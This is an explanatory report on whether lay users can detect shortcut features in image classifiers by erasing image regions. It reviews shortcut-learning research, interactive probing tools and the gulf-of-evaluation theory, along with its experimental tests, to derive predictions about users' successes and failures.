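# Can Lay Users Find a Vision Model's Shortcuts by Painting and Erasing Image Regions? What the Gulf of Evaluation Predicts

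## What is a shortcut feature, and how would a user look for one by erasing parts of an image?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and gives each of a fixed set of labels a score. It can rely on a shortcut feature, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. For example, a classifier might correctly label a photograph "horse" because of a photographer's mark in the corner, and then fail on photographs of horses without the mark.

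Several research groups have built tools that let people look for such cues by hand. The user covers part of a picture, the classifier scores the result, and the user sees whether the answer has changed. The makers want these tools to work for lay users, people without training in machine learning. Whether lay users can find shortcuts this way depends partly on the classifier and partly on what they can tell from the screen. Edwin Hutchins, James Hollan and Donald Norman described this second difficulty in 1985 as the "gulf of evaluation", the distance between what a system displays and a judgement of whether the user's goal has been met.

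### What a classifier puts out

A picture reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, which give the amount of red, green and blue at each point. From the grid the classifier computes one raw score per label. Many classifiers use the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Raw scores can be any number, positive or negative, so a last step called softmax turns them into shares:

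$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score for label $i$, and $p_i$ is its confidence score, a number between 0 and 1. The confidence scores for all labels sum to 1. If a classifier has only three labels, with raw scores of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "fox", the confidence scores are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If an edit to the picture then raises only the raw score for "dog", to 4, the confidence score for "cat" drops to about 0.49, even though its raw score is still 4.

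Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* that a softmax confidence score of 0.9 does not guarantee that a model is right nine times out of ten. When they checked a network on 10,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, its scores were much too close to 0 and 1.

### How training produces shortcuts

Developers train a classifier to recognise horses by supplying labelled pictures rather than written rules. An optimisation procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until it makes fewer errors on those pictures, but the procedure has no information about which part of a picture the label refers to. According to *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), models use a predictive cue whether or not it fits the intended task, because the objective is only to minimise error. The paper's examples are cues that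 people can hardly see, such as the traces that a camera or file compression leaves in the pixels.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, so it had learned to use position. A person would have used shape, but position worked just as well on the training pictures. Ordinary testing misses shortcuts like this because developers usually set aside a random portion of their pictures as a test set, and any accidental link between a cue and a label in the training pictures is also present in the test set.

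*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, uses "spurious correlation" to mean that a feature irrelevant to the task is correlated with the label in the data, whether or not a model uses that feature. The feature becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the task. Water behind a bird is irrelevant to recognising waterbirds by their bodies, but it is the right evidence for labelling habitats.

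The horse with the mark in the corner is a real case. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on the same pictures from a public set of 9,963 photographs. About one fifth of the horse pictures in the set carried a source tag, a kind of watermark. One classifier was a Fisher vector model, a design that predates modern neural networks. Cutting out the tag sharply weakened this model's evidence for "horse", and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The other classifier, a deep neural network, had not taken this shortcut, since its answer hardly changed when the tag was removed.

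Deep networks pick up watermarks in photographs. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) pasted random Chinese characters onto ImageNet photographs and found that the characters affected the scores for labels unrelated to text, such as "monitor" and "broom". They describe this sensitivity as common to all 20 networks they tested, including the widely used ResNet-50.

The usual example of a background shortcut is the cow. Most photographs of cows show grass, so grass predicts "cow", and a classifier that has learned this can fail on a cow at the beach. Current models still rely on scenery. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 of them and found that placing the object on a neutral backdrop lowered accuracy by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. When they removed the object and kept the scenery, six representative models still gave the missing object's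 label 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 labels.

Texture is a different sort of cue because it lies on the object itself. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed ResNet-50 a photograph of a cat, which it labeled "tabby cat" with a confidence score of 0.71. When they replaced the cat's fur with elephant skin, the network's top label became "Indian elephant", at 0.64. People shown similar pictures mostly went by shape. Researchers disagree about how much networks depend on texture in ordinary photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found that a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% after they scrambled the local shapes.

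### Looking for a shortcut by erasure

Erasure means covering or removing an image region before the classifier sees the picture. Researchers call this occlusion or masking. Erasure is called inpainting if software fills the hole with plausible image content. A probe consists of making one edit and reading the classifier's new answer, and a user looking for a shortcut makes a series of probes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives a tagged photograph of a horse a confidence score of 0.95 for "horse". When the user covers only the meadow, the score is 0.93. It is 0.30 when they cover only the tag, and 0.88 when they cover only the horse. These results suggest that the classifier relies more on the tag than on the horse or the meadow.

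Yun (2024), in *Interaction as Explanation*, built a web prototype for this kind of search. It runs as a loop:

1. The page shows a photograph, the classifier's top label and that label's confidence score as a percentage.
2. The user paints over the parts that they think do not affect the result.
3. The user presses a button, and the page sends the masked picture to a server.
4. The server runs a ResNet-50 with ImageNet's labels, applies softmax and returns the one label with the highest score.
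5. The user compares the new label and score with the old ones.
6. The user paints over more of the picture, or erases some of the paint, and requests another classification.

The prototype's button names can be misleading. Painting hides a region, so it counts as an erasure in the sense defined above, while the "erasing" mode removes the paint and reveals the region again.

The order of work also differs from the invented example. Yun's users begin by covering the parts they believe are unimportant. Someone who assumes that only the horse counts would cover everything else, including the tag. A lower score would contradict this assumption, but the user would have to uncover the picture bit by bit to see which part had mattered. The screen gives limited help because it shows only the top label, so the score for "horse" disappears once that label falls to second place.

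Yun argues that heat maps, the coloured overlays with which most explanation methods mark important pixels, mainly suit experts, whereas painting lets end users test the classifier directly. A patient or doctor could cover a suspected tumour and see whether the diagnosis changes. The paper's largest claim is that users can discern the features critical to the classifier's decisions, "aligning their mental models with the model's logic". A mental model is a person's working idea of how something operates, but the paper's evidence covers only the classifier's behaviour. Yun edited five photographs and recorded the new labels and scores. A coffee mug, for instance, was labelled a "pill bottle" once paint hid its handle. The paper reports no user study and calls one essential, so the claim about mental models remains a hypothesis.

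*Interactive Classification for Deep Learning Interpretation* (Cabrera, Hohman and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier tool that uses inpainting instead of paint. The user highlights a region, and one of two algorithms fills it in. Telea is quick and runs in the browser, while PatchMatch gives better fills but needs a separate server. A small network (SqueezeNet or MobileNet) then classifies the edited image almost at once, and the user can compare the top five labels and their scores before and after the edit. The user can also request a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the classification.

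Cabrera and colleagues wanted people to be able to ask "what if" questions, such as what happens to the label "dock" if someone erases the boats' masts (it changes to "ocean liner"). They let the user choose the region because people pick out meaningful things, such as a mast or a glove, whereas automatic methods had placed grey squares at random or cut the picture into segments that might not match any object. They intended the system for the general public as well as researchers, and hoped it would help people explore how far humans and machines "think alike". They too report no user study.

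In *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021), the user outlines a region and can then recolour, resize, rotate or move it, or remove it and have software inpaint the gap. A table compares the label percentages before and after the edit. The tool can also run LIME, an automatic method that hides many random combinations of image segments and estimates from the resulting scores how much each segment contributed. Hryniewska and colleagues say that people unfamiliar with programming can use the interface. Their study of 20 participants with mixed experience collected ratings of LIMEcraft and LIME but did not measure whether anyone found a shortcut. The participants disagreed on whether the image edits made a model's weaknesses easier to detect.

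### One picture or the whole model

Each probe in these tools tests the model on a single picture. A user might find that covering the source tag in one photograph lowers the score for "horse". This is a local explanation, and the user can check it on the screen. The claim that the classifier uses source tags to recognise horses is a global explanation, because it describes the model in general and extends to photographs the user has never opened.

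Erasing parts of a single picture can miss a shortcut that the model uses on other pictures. When Lapuschkin and colleagues used a computer to sort the Fisher vector model's decisions on horse pictures, they found that it relied on the horse and rider in some pictures, on hurdles and similar surroundings in others, and on the tag in others. Four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so a user could erase every part of one of those in turn without finding the shortcut.

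A claim about the model therefore needs a measure taken over many pictures. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) define one in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They take pictures that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to the label in question, add the cue to each, and measure the fraction that the model switches to that label. If adding a source tag to 100 photographs of cars and dogs makes the model label 90 of them "horse", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues treat a model as reliant on a cue when the score exceeds 0.85, and as normal when it stays below 0.1 for every label and every cue they planted. Users of the tools by Yun and by Cabrera and colleagues cannot run this test, because it requires adding the cue and those tools only remove things.

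### What it means to find shortcuts reliably

Adebayo and colleagues studied automatic explanations, but the situation they describe is also the right one for studying editing by hand. An engineer receives a classifier that is meant to detect arthritis in knee X-rays but relies on a hospital's tag in the image. Nobody has mentioned the tag, so the engineer has to discover it, which is much harder than confirming someone else's suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues also compare models that rely on a planted cue with models that do not, because a method that flags the cue in a model that doesn't use it has raised a false alarm.

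In this report, lay users using an erasing tool *reliably find* shortcuts if they have a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate, across users and across models, when nobody has told them which shortcut to look for. The hit rate is how often users report a shortcut that the model uses, and the false-alarm rate is how often they report one that it doesn't use.

The hit rate or the false-alarm rate alone can be misleading. Suppose 50 people probe a classifier that relies on backgrounds and another 50 probe one that does not. In the first group, 40 people report that the background drives the answer, a hit rate of 0.8. If 35 people in the second group report the same, the false-alarm rate is 0.7, and most of the apparent success comes from a readiness to blame backgrounds. Success with a single model is also weak evidence that people can find shortcuts, because its shortcut may be one that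 anybody would try first.

Whether users have been told what the shortcut is matters most in tools that let them pick the region. Hryniewska and colleagues acknowledge that users of their own tool will not mark an element they do not expect to be important.

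## What is the gulf of evaluation, and how has the theory behind it fared in tests?

A user who paints over part of a photograph has to decide where to paint and then make sense of the new label and score. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, named both difficulties, though they had spreadsheets and text editors in mind. They wanted to explain the appeal of a then-new kind of software that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had called "direct manipulation". In such software, the object of interest stays on the screen, the user acts on it physically or with labelled buttons instead of typing commands, and every small, reversible step has an immediately visible effect. Shneiderman expected beginners to learn these systems quickly, and all users to see immediately whether their actions were bringing them closer to their goals. Hutchins and colleagues thought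 the idea was promising but unexplained, and were sure that it had drawbacks as well as benefits.

### The two gulfs

People think of their goals in their own terms, but a computer accepts only certain actions and displays only certain things. The gulf of execution is the distance from the user's goal to the actions the system accepts, and the gulf of evaluation is the distance from what the system displays back to that goal. Crossing either gulf takes mental effort, and Hutchins and colleagues propose that an interface feels more direct the less of this effort it requires.

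Designers can partly bridge the gulf of evaluation by building displays that are easy to read and give the user a good conceptual model of the system. Users have to bridge the rest, and with enough practice they may stop noticing that they do it. One expert in vi, a text editor with terse commands, told Hutchins and colleagues that thinking of deleting a word was enough to make the fingers type "dw". They reply that this kind of practice doesn't narrow the gulf, because the expert has memorised a way across that a beginner would still have to work out.

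The width of a gulf also depends on the task. A piano is more direct than a violin for sounding a middle C, because it has one key for that note, but a violin is more direct for adding vibrato, because a pianist has no contact with the string. Similarly, the width of the gulf of evaluation in a tool's display depends on what the user wants to find out.

### Perceiving, interpreting and evaluating

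Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, breaks the crossing of each gulf into steps. To cross the gulf of execution, the user forms an intention, specifies a sequence of actions and executes it. To cross the gulf of evaluation, the user perceives the system's state, interprets it and evaluates it against the goal. Someone running a bath, for instance, perceives that the thermometer's column has reached a certain mark, interprets this as 45 degrees and evaluates it as too hot. Setting the goal brings the total to seven stages. Norman offers these stages as an approximation that is useful in design, and does not believe that human activity really divides cleanly into them. People skip some stages and repeat others.

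The chapter's main example is a writer who dislikes the look of a printed draft of a letter and wants to improve it. That leads to a second intention, to replace the indented paragraphs with block paragraphs, and then to a third, to change every ".pp" in the file to ".sp". The text editor shows the new codes, so the writer can check there whether the third was carried out. To check the first, the writer has to format the file, print the letter and look at it. Norman calls this the problem of level and says that the usual kinds of display do not help with it.

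Delay makes evaluation harder still, because by the time the result appears the user may have forgotten what they did and why. Norman's own refrigerator combined a delay with a hidden mechanism. It had two controls, labelled "freezer" and "fresh food", and an instruction plate that said to allow 24 hours for the temperatures to settle. The controls interacted, although their labels suggested that each set the temperature of one compartment. Norman suspected that the refrigerator had one cooling unit and one thermostat, and that one control set the thermostat while the other divided the cold air between the compartments. Without a workable model of the machine, an owner could read both temperatures correctly and still turn the wrong control.

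Users build such a model from what they can see and read, including the controls, display, error messages and manual. Norman calls this the system image. The designer's own model reaches users only through the system image. If that image is misleading, as the refrigerator's labels were, their model will probably be wrong in the same way.

### Semantic and articulatory distance

Hutchins and colleagues treat an interface as a kind of language. A typed command, a movement of the mouse and a number on the screen are expressions in it, and each has a meaning and a physical form. Semantic distance is how far the meaning of an expression lies from what the user wants to know or do. Articulatory distance is how far its physical form lies from its meaning. Both distances occur in both gulfs, and the table gives an example of each combination. The two input examples come from *Evaluating Two Aspects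 of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits* (Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez, 1992), which later tested the account.

| | Semantic distance | Articulatory distance |
|---|---|---|
| Input (gulf of execution) | The user wants to delete every file whose name ends in "text", and no single action does this | The user has to type "cat" to display a file |
| Output (gulf of evaluation) | The user wants to know how fast a tank is filling, and the gauge gives the level | The user follows a changing quantity in a table of numbers instead of on a moving graph |

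On the output side, the two distances match the last two of Norman's stages, interpreting and evaluating. The user interprets the output by working out its meaning from its form, then evaluates it by comparing that meaning with the goal.

The tank is the paper's worked example of semantic distance in the gulf of evaluation. It comes from Steamer, a training system for the steam plants of large ships. The user wants to control how fast the water rises, but the display shows only the current level. The rate is

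$$r = \frac{h_2 - h_1}{t_2 - t_1}$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the levels at times $t_1$ and $t_2$. The user therefore has to take a reading, remember it, take another and work out the difference.

Suppose the water level is 40 centimetres at the start and 43 after ten seconds, so it is rising at 0.3 centimetres a second. The user then turns a valve, and ten seconds later the level is 45. The rate has dropped to 0.2, so the valve has slowed the flow. To learn this, the user had to take three readings, do two subtractions and compare the results. If they misremember the middle reading as 42, they will calculate rates of 0.2 and then 0.3 and wrongly conclude that the valve sped up the flow, even though every gauge reading was correct.

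A second version of the display shows the rate of change as a graphic, so the user can compare the output with the goal directly, without mental arithmetic. The drawback is that a display designed closely around one question may work badly for others, and one designed to answer every question becomes hard to learn.

The gauge contains everything the user needs, but the user has to work to extract it. Other displays may lack the answer altogether. Hutchins and colleagues allow for this when they ask whether an interface language can express what one wants, and whether it can do so concisely. If an output cannot express what the user needs to know, no amount of effort by the user will close the gap.

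### Direct engagement

Short distances explain why a system takes little effort to use, but Hutchins and colleagues think that the best direct manipulation systems also provide direct engagement, the feeling of handling the objects of interest themselves. They contrast interfaces where the user and the computer hold a conversation about a world the user cannot see with interfaces that are themselves a small world that changes in response to the user's actions.

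On most systems of the time, for example, a command for listing files printed their names, and nothing the user did to a printed name affected the file. In a model world, the listing would present the files themselves, ready for the next operation. Users can then include the computer's output in their next input, which makes the picture of a file feel like the file. The paper compares users of such a system to a theatre audience who willingly forget that the people on stage are actors.

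At a minimum, the feeling of engagement requires that both distances be short on both sides, that outputs be usable as inputs, that responses come without delay unless delay belongs to the subject matter, and that the interface not draw attention to itself. Hutchins and colleagues admit that they know little about what produces the feeling. They also describe systems in which users can feel engaged with the world on the screen and wrongly believe they are getting work done, when they are giving instructions at too low a level for the task.

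### The limits its authors state

The last part of the 1985 paper describes the weaknesses of direct manipulation. Repetitive work usually goes better with a script, a written description of steps that the computer can repeat. Variables are awkward because a variable can stand for any value, while an object on the screen is always some particular thing. For the same reason, it is hard to show whether a picture represents one element or a whole class. It is much harder to point at "every file nobody has opened this year" than at a single file. Precision is also difficult, because someone who draws or drags by hand has to supply the accuracy that a typed number would have guaranteed.

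Hutchins and colleagues also warn readers "not to equate directness with ease of use". If the interface became invisible, users would still face the difficulties of the subject itself. Someone who knows too little about the subject to form a sensible intention may complain that the program is hard to use, but the program is not at fault and a more direct one would not help. An interface that fits the way people already think about a domain may also keep them thinking that way, when the computer could have offered them a new way.

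They answered "Yes and no" when considering whether direct manipulation would live up to its promise. They expected it to replace much existing software but not conventional programming languages, because words and symbols can express abstractions that objects on a screen cannot.

### What kind of theory this is

Hutchins and colleagues call direct manipulation "an orienting notion" and say that it cannot be quantified in itself. They give no criteria for classifying an interface as direct. Every gain in directness means giving something up, and they know of no way to measure the tradeoff. They offer a vocabulary for describing what a designer gains and gives up.

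Norman is similarly cautious. After stating that an interface will be easier and more pleasant to use if the user's goals map simply onto the machine's variables and back, he adds, "at least so goes the theory". In the same chapter, he defends approximate theories by pointing out that engineers do well with them. One of his examples is a model of short-term memory as five slots that each hold one item, which he calls wrong in all its details but accurate enough for most design work. A designer can use that model to estimate how many items a user will be able to keep in mind, but the account of the gulfs provides no way to calculate what share of users will misread a given display.

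The paper does support comparisons. If two displays serve the same task, and one states the answer in terms of the user's goal while the other leaves the user a calculation, the second should take more effort. Predicting more errors requires another assumption, because the paper mainly sets out to explain effort and the feeling of directness. Its closest claim about errors is a remark on the gulf of execution, which describes the planning and translation that a wide gulf demands as "rife with opportunities for error". It is plausible that the extra effort produces wrong conclusions, as the misremembered water level suggests, but this needs to be tested.

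Tests of the theory can also be circular. Ballas and colleagues point out that any interface a person uses successfully has, by definition, bridged the gulfs. If researchers infer the width of a gulf from how well people do, no result could count against the theory. A fair test has to establish which interface has the wider gulf before anyone uses either one.

### A test in a simulated cockpit

Early comparisons mostly favoured direct manipulation. Karat (1987) found that users performed much better with a direct manipulation system than with a command language. Formal models of what users needed to know for each system failed to predict the size of the advantage, which Karat attributed to the models ignoring errors. But in a review of this work, Ballas and colleagues note that one type of file-management task went better with Karat's command language, and that in another early comparison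 new users did worse with icons than with menus or typed commands. None of these studies separated the effects of distance from those of engagement.

Ballas and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory built four interfaces for a single task. In one window, participants followed a moving target with a joystick. In the other, they judged whether aircraft and missile sites were hostile or neutral. The computer took over the judging whenever the joystick task became difficult and handed it back when the task became easier. People often respond slowly just after such a handover, a slump the researchers called the automation deficit. They predicted that direct manipulation would reduce it.

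The researchers varied semantic distance by changing the display. Half the participants saw a radar-like picture with moving symbols, which the researchers classed as low in distance because it resembles the way a pilot thinks about the situation. The other half saw a table of the relevant figures for each target. The researchers varied engagement by changing the means of input, so participants either touched the target itself on a touchscreen or used a separate keypad. The picture with the touchscreen was the full direct manipulation interface, and the table with the keypad was the command language. Twenty members of the laboratory's staff took part, five on each interface. Two of the twenty were licensed pilots.

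The researchers compared response times for the first and seventh decisions after a handover. People using full direct manipulation were as fast on the first as on the seventh, while those using either of the mixed interfaces were slow at first and then improved. The difference among interfaces was statistically significant in the 12 people whom the researchers tested again four months later (F(3,8) = 11.9, p < .002), and the results for all 20 were similar.

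Ballas and colleagues took this as considerable support for the theory, and the full direct manipulation interface performed best, as they had predicted. The command language results fit the theory less well. That interface lacked both ingredients and should have had the largest deficit, but the mixed interfaces did. People using the command language were slow on both the first decision and the seventh, so the two differed little. The researchers concluded that the effects of distance and engagement do not simply add up. The samples were also small, with about three people per interface in the retest.

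Other results limit the claim further. Over all decisions, the four interfaces did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy, because users of the less direct ones caught up when fewer targets needed attention. People who used the touchscreen were also worse at the joystick task just after a handover. Which display was better depended on the decision. The deficit was smaller with the table when participants only had to confirm a colour code, but smaller with the picture when they had to watch how a target behaved and then classify it (F(1,16) = 7.89, p < .02 for the interaction). The theory had not predicted the table's advantage. Ballas and colleagues suggest that a person who needs a single value gains nothing from a picture of the whole scene.

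Participants were right on 95% of the confirmations and 78% of the classifications, and they did worst where they had to notice whether a number was changing. A fighter was hostile if its bearing stayed constant, so participants had to compare readings over time, as the user of the water tank does with the level. This is the best evidence in the experiment that such a comparison reduces accuracy as well as requiring effort, although the researchers did not design that part of the task to test it.

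Participants who used the picture also felt more aware of the situation at the end of an automated period, and better able to anticipate the next handover, than those who used the table. Both displays had shown the same events at the same times.

### Modelling the same task

*Computational Modeling of Multimodal I/O in Simulated Cockpits* (Kieras, 2001) gives a different explanation of the deficit. Kieras and David Meyer had simulated the cockpit task with EPIC, a computer model of human perception, thought and movement. In the experiment, when participants used the radar-like picture with the keypad, the first keystroke after a handover was 1,312 milliseconds slower than the matching keystroke later on. According to the simulation, most of this delay comes from looking, because the participant has been ignoring the second window, returns to find several targets waiting, and may inspect the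 wrong one first.

If so, the deficit should vanish when only one target needs attention at the handover. Ballas's group tested this, and it did. Changing the number of waiting targets was enough to produce or remove the effect, even though that number affects neither semantic nor articulatory distance. The result does not refute the 1985 account, since a good display can shorten a search.

In a follow-up experiment, each target had a sound that seemed to come from its position on the screen. The sounds were meant to lead people straight to the right target and shrink the deficit, but they produced a small gain on all decisions instead. This result matched a model in which the sound only triggered a reflex eye movement. A model in which people used the sound to choose a target wrongly predicted a much smaller deficit and no gain elsewhere.

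Simulations of this sort need an assumption about strategy, and Kieras reports that this choice makes a huge difference to predicted performance. The solution was to build two models for each interface, one using the fastest strategy people are capable of and the other the slowest that a reasonable person would follow. Real performance should fall between them. Kieras, Meyer and Ballas (2001), in *Towards demystification of direct manipulation*, applied this method to the original cockpit data to compare two of the interfaces, which differ in how far they support direct manipulation. They observe at the outset that so many psychological mechanisms interact in direct manipulation that performance is "hard to predict on intuitive or informal grounds". A prediction that rests only on the two distances is informal in this sense. It can indicate which display should take more work, but it is little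 help in judging how large the difference will be or whether something else, such as crowding, will outweigh it.

### Cheap moves and planning

Effort has so far appeared only as a drawback, but research on puzzles suggests that it can also help people. The usual puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs of different sizes sits on one of three pegs, and the solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so three discs need seven. Solvers who plan ahead can come close to this minimum, but trial and error usually takes more moves.

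Gunnvald Svendsen's 1991 paper *The influence of interface style on problem solving* compared people who solved this puzzle by typing commands with people who moved the discs directly on the screen. The command users learned more about the puzzle. Kenton O'Hara and Stephen Payne, in a 1994 report and a 1998 journal article, gave the general explanation that people plan more when each action takes more effort. If a move takes a line of typing, it helps to think two or three moves ahead. If it takes one click and another click undoes it, trying the move is easier than thinking about it. In *Balloons, Boats and Ponies*, Holst, Churchill and Gilmore (1997) draw on both lines of work to claim that indirect commands, slow responses and errors that are hard to undo encourage active problem solving, and help people remember what they have learned and apply it elsewhere. Shneiderman had praised direct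 manipulation partly for its quick feedback and easy reversal.

Part of the reason may be that users can get information from the display when they need it instead of recalling it, which Gray and Fu (2004) describe as a widely touted advantage of direct manipulation. A solver can then choose each move by looking at the discs' current positions, without ever forming a plan. But the opposite prediction is also reasonable, because an interface that takes effort to operate uses up attention that the solver could have spent on the puzzle.

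Some results support this. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports an experiment with a three-disc Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle about monsters and globes that has the same structure but is normally much harder for people. Those who solved the monster puzzle by direct manipulation took half as long as those who used pencil and paper. This does not contradict Svendsen, because the experiment compared direct manipulation with pencil and paper rather than typed commands, and solving a puzzle quickly is different from learning how it works.

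Noyes and Garland (2003), in *Solving the Tower of Hanoi*, found both tendencies in three studies that compared a computer version, a physical model and working in the head. People who worked in their heads were the most efficient in their moves, but they took longer and were more likely to fail. More people solved the puzzle on the computer, but they used more moves. The people working in their heads also had to talk aloud, which may explain part of their efficiency, so it cannot all be attributed to the lack of a display.

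In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver knows the rules and can see on the screen when the puzzle is finished. The gulf of evaluation is therefore narrow, and the experiments measure how the time or effort a move takes affects planning. Someone working out an unknown rule from a machine's responses, as Norman did with the refrigerator, is also tempted to try things without a plan, but has no final position on the screen to confirm that the answer is right.

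## What does the theory predict for a lay user who probes a classifier?

Hutchins and colleagues wrote about spreadsheets, text editors and steam plants, and neither Yun nor Cabrera and colleagues mention the gulfs when describing their tools. Any prediction about people who paint over photographs must therefore be derived from the 1985 text, which does not cover that task. The closest precedent is *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021), which describes a tool that lets doctors edit a recorded heartbeat and see how a classifier's answer changes. Its designers aimed to narrow both gulfs, but they did not use the theory to predict where users would fail.

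### Why painting might be enough

Painting over a photograph meets nearly all of Shneiderman's criteria for direct manipulation. The photograph stays on the screen, the user edits it by hand and can undo any stroke, and a new label appears soon afterwards. Both distances are short on the input side. A user who wants to know how the classifier does without the watermark covers the watermark, so the intention and the action have almost the same meaning. The action also resembles what it stands for, since people ordinarily hide things by covering them. Hutchins and colleagues name such mimicry as one way to make an input direct. The user can then paint on the edited photograph, which meets their requirement that outputs be usable as inputs.

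On the output side, they argue that fast feedback lets people judge the result of an action by eye, much as they do in the physical world, with less to keep in mind. Users of the tool by Cabrera and colleagues can see the label change from "dock" to "ocean liner" without calculating anything.

Some researchers expect such tools to let people test any idea they have about a model. According to *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021), which presents an image editor connected to a classifier, users can express a hypothesis about what the classifier is sensitive to as an edit and see the hypothesis verified or falsified. The paper extends this claim to "Clever Hans" artefacts, which are shortcuts like the watermark on the horse pictures. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) makes a similar case for text. Its participants have three minutes to edit a passage to lower a model's confidence,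 and they see the prediction and confidence update as they type. The paper concludes that they can validate any hypothesis about how the model's inputs relate to its outputs.

The heartbeat tool's classifier sorted single beats into one normal and three abnormal types, and users could stretch, compress, amplify or dampen any part of the trace. The participants were 11 physicians and three medical students, and ten of the 14 used the editor to test a hypothesis. One physician suspected that the model had classified a beat as abnormal because it was narrow, and correctly predicted that stretching it would change the answer to normal.

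### What the screen leaves the user to work out

The physician asked about a single beat. Someone looking for a shortcut wants to know what the model relies on across pictures, which the screen does not show.

Let $f(x)$ be the confidence score that the classifier gives to one chosen label, such as "horse", for a picture $x$. Let $x_{\setminus S}$ be the same picture with region $S$ erased. After an edit, the screen shows

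$$f(x_{\setminus S})$$

The user wants to know how far the score falls, on average, when the suspected cue disappears:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i) - f(x_{i\setminus S_i})\right]$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are pictures that contain the cue, and $S_i$ is the region it occupies in picture $i$, since a watermark may appear in different places. Whether a fall in the score fairly measures reliance on the cue also depends on how the tool fills the erased region, but the user would have to do the same arithmetic even with a perfect eraser.

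The tool displays a score, but the user needs the average change in the score when the cue is covered. The water tank had the same problem, because its gauge showed a level and the user wanted a rate. For each picture, the user has to find the cue, remember the score, cover the cue and subtract, while keeping a running tally of the differences. With 20 pictures, this takes 20 careful masks, 40 readings and 20 subtractions before the user can work out the average.

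Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user erases the watermark from five photographs of horses.

| Photograph | Score before | Score after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The average fall is 0.30. Even when reading the screen correctly, a user who stopped after photograph A would think the watermark accounted for most of the score, and one who stopped after B would think it hardly mattered.

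Yun's prototype shows only the top label and its score, so a user may be unable to do even the first subtraction. In one of Yun's own trials, the network gave "golden retriever" a score of 0.49 once paint hid the background. When the paint covered everything except the dog's face, the screen showed "labrador retriever" at 0.83. The scores for all labels sum to 1, so "golden retriever" could have had at most 0.17, a fall of at least 0.32, but the user can't find the exact figure from the screen. Someone who followed only the number would see confidence rise from 0.49 to 0.83.

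The side-by-side lists in Cabrera and colleagues' tool make the subtraction easy as long as the label stays in the top five, but users still have to do the averaging themselves. This is what Norman called the problem of level, because the screen shows whether an edit changed the answer for one picture, while the user's larger goal is to learn how the model behaves.

### Five predictions

The distances of a single edit are short but the distance to $R$ is long, which suggests that a user will do well at some parts of the task and badly at others. The 1985 paper's remarks on precision, knowledge and engagement lead to three more expectations.

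1. Users will easily notice what an edit does to a single picture. A changed label is the kind of fast, visible result that people can judge by eye. Small changes in the score should be harder to use, because someone can see 0.82 become 0.74 without knowing whether that matters. When the heartbeat study showed its participants a probability and a trace with the important parts highlighted, eight of the 14 had trouble judging how far to trust the answer.

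2. Users will struggle to reach correct general claims about the model. Besides the missing average, there is the difficulty that direct manipulation has in showing whether a picture represents one thing or a whole class. A half-painted photograph of a horse looks the same whether the user treats it as that photograph or as a stand-in for all photographs of horses. The account does not settle whether people will generalise too quickly or refuse to generalise at all. Yun generalises quickly. After uncovering some seats in one photograph of a cinema, which brought back the label "cinema", Yun concludes that seats are crucial for cinema images.

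3. Imprecise masks will blur the result, because direct manipulation makes the user responsible for accuracy. If a stroke meant for the watermark also covers a hoof, the fall in the score combines the effects of both. If it misses a corner of the watermark, the score may barely move. Averaging over many pictures reduces the effect of random slips but not of a habit, such as always painting some of the grass around the mark. Users whose tool outlines objects for them should therefore reach more accurate conclusions than users who paint freehand.

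4. Users who do not know what shortcuts look like will ask poor questions. Hutchins and colleagues say that direct manipulation does not make up for a poor understanding of the task domain, and the domain here is the behaviour of classifiers. Someone who knows horses well but has never heard of a watermark shortcut has good reason to cover the ears, mane and legs, and little reason to cover the corner of the picture. A short lesson on common shortcuts should then raise the hit rate even if the tool stays the same.

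5. Users' sense of direct contact can outrun their understanding. This applies the 1985 paper's warning about engagement without real progress. A user who paints, sees the label flip and paints again may feel close to the model after 30 edits of one photograph. The prediction is that confidence will exceed accuracy, and that the gap will be larger for claims about the model than for claims about the picture.

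The heartbeat study has some early evidence on the fourth prediction. Some participants, especially the medical students, did not use the editor because they could not think of a hypothesis to test. The medical students often said they "didn't know enough". Other participants found the range of possible edits too open-ended.

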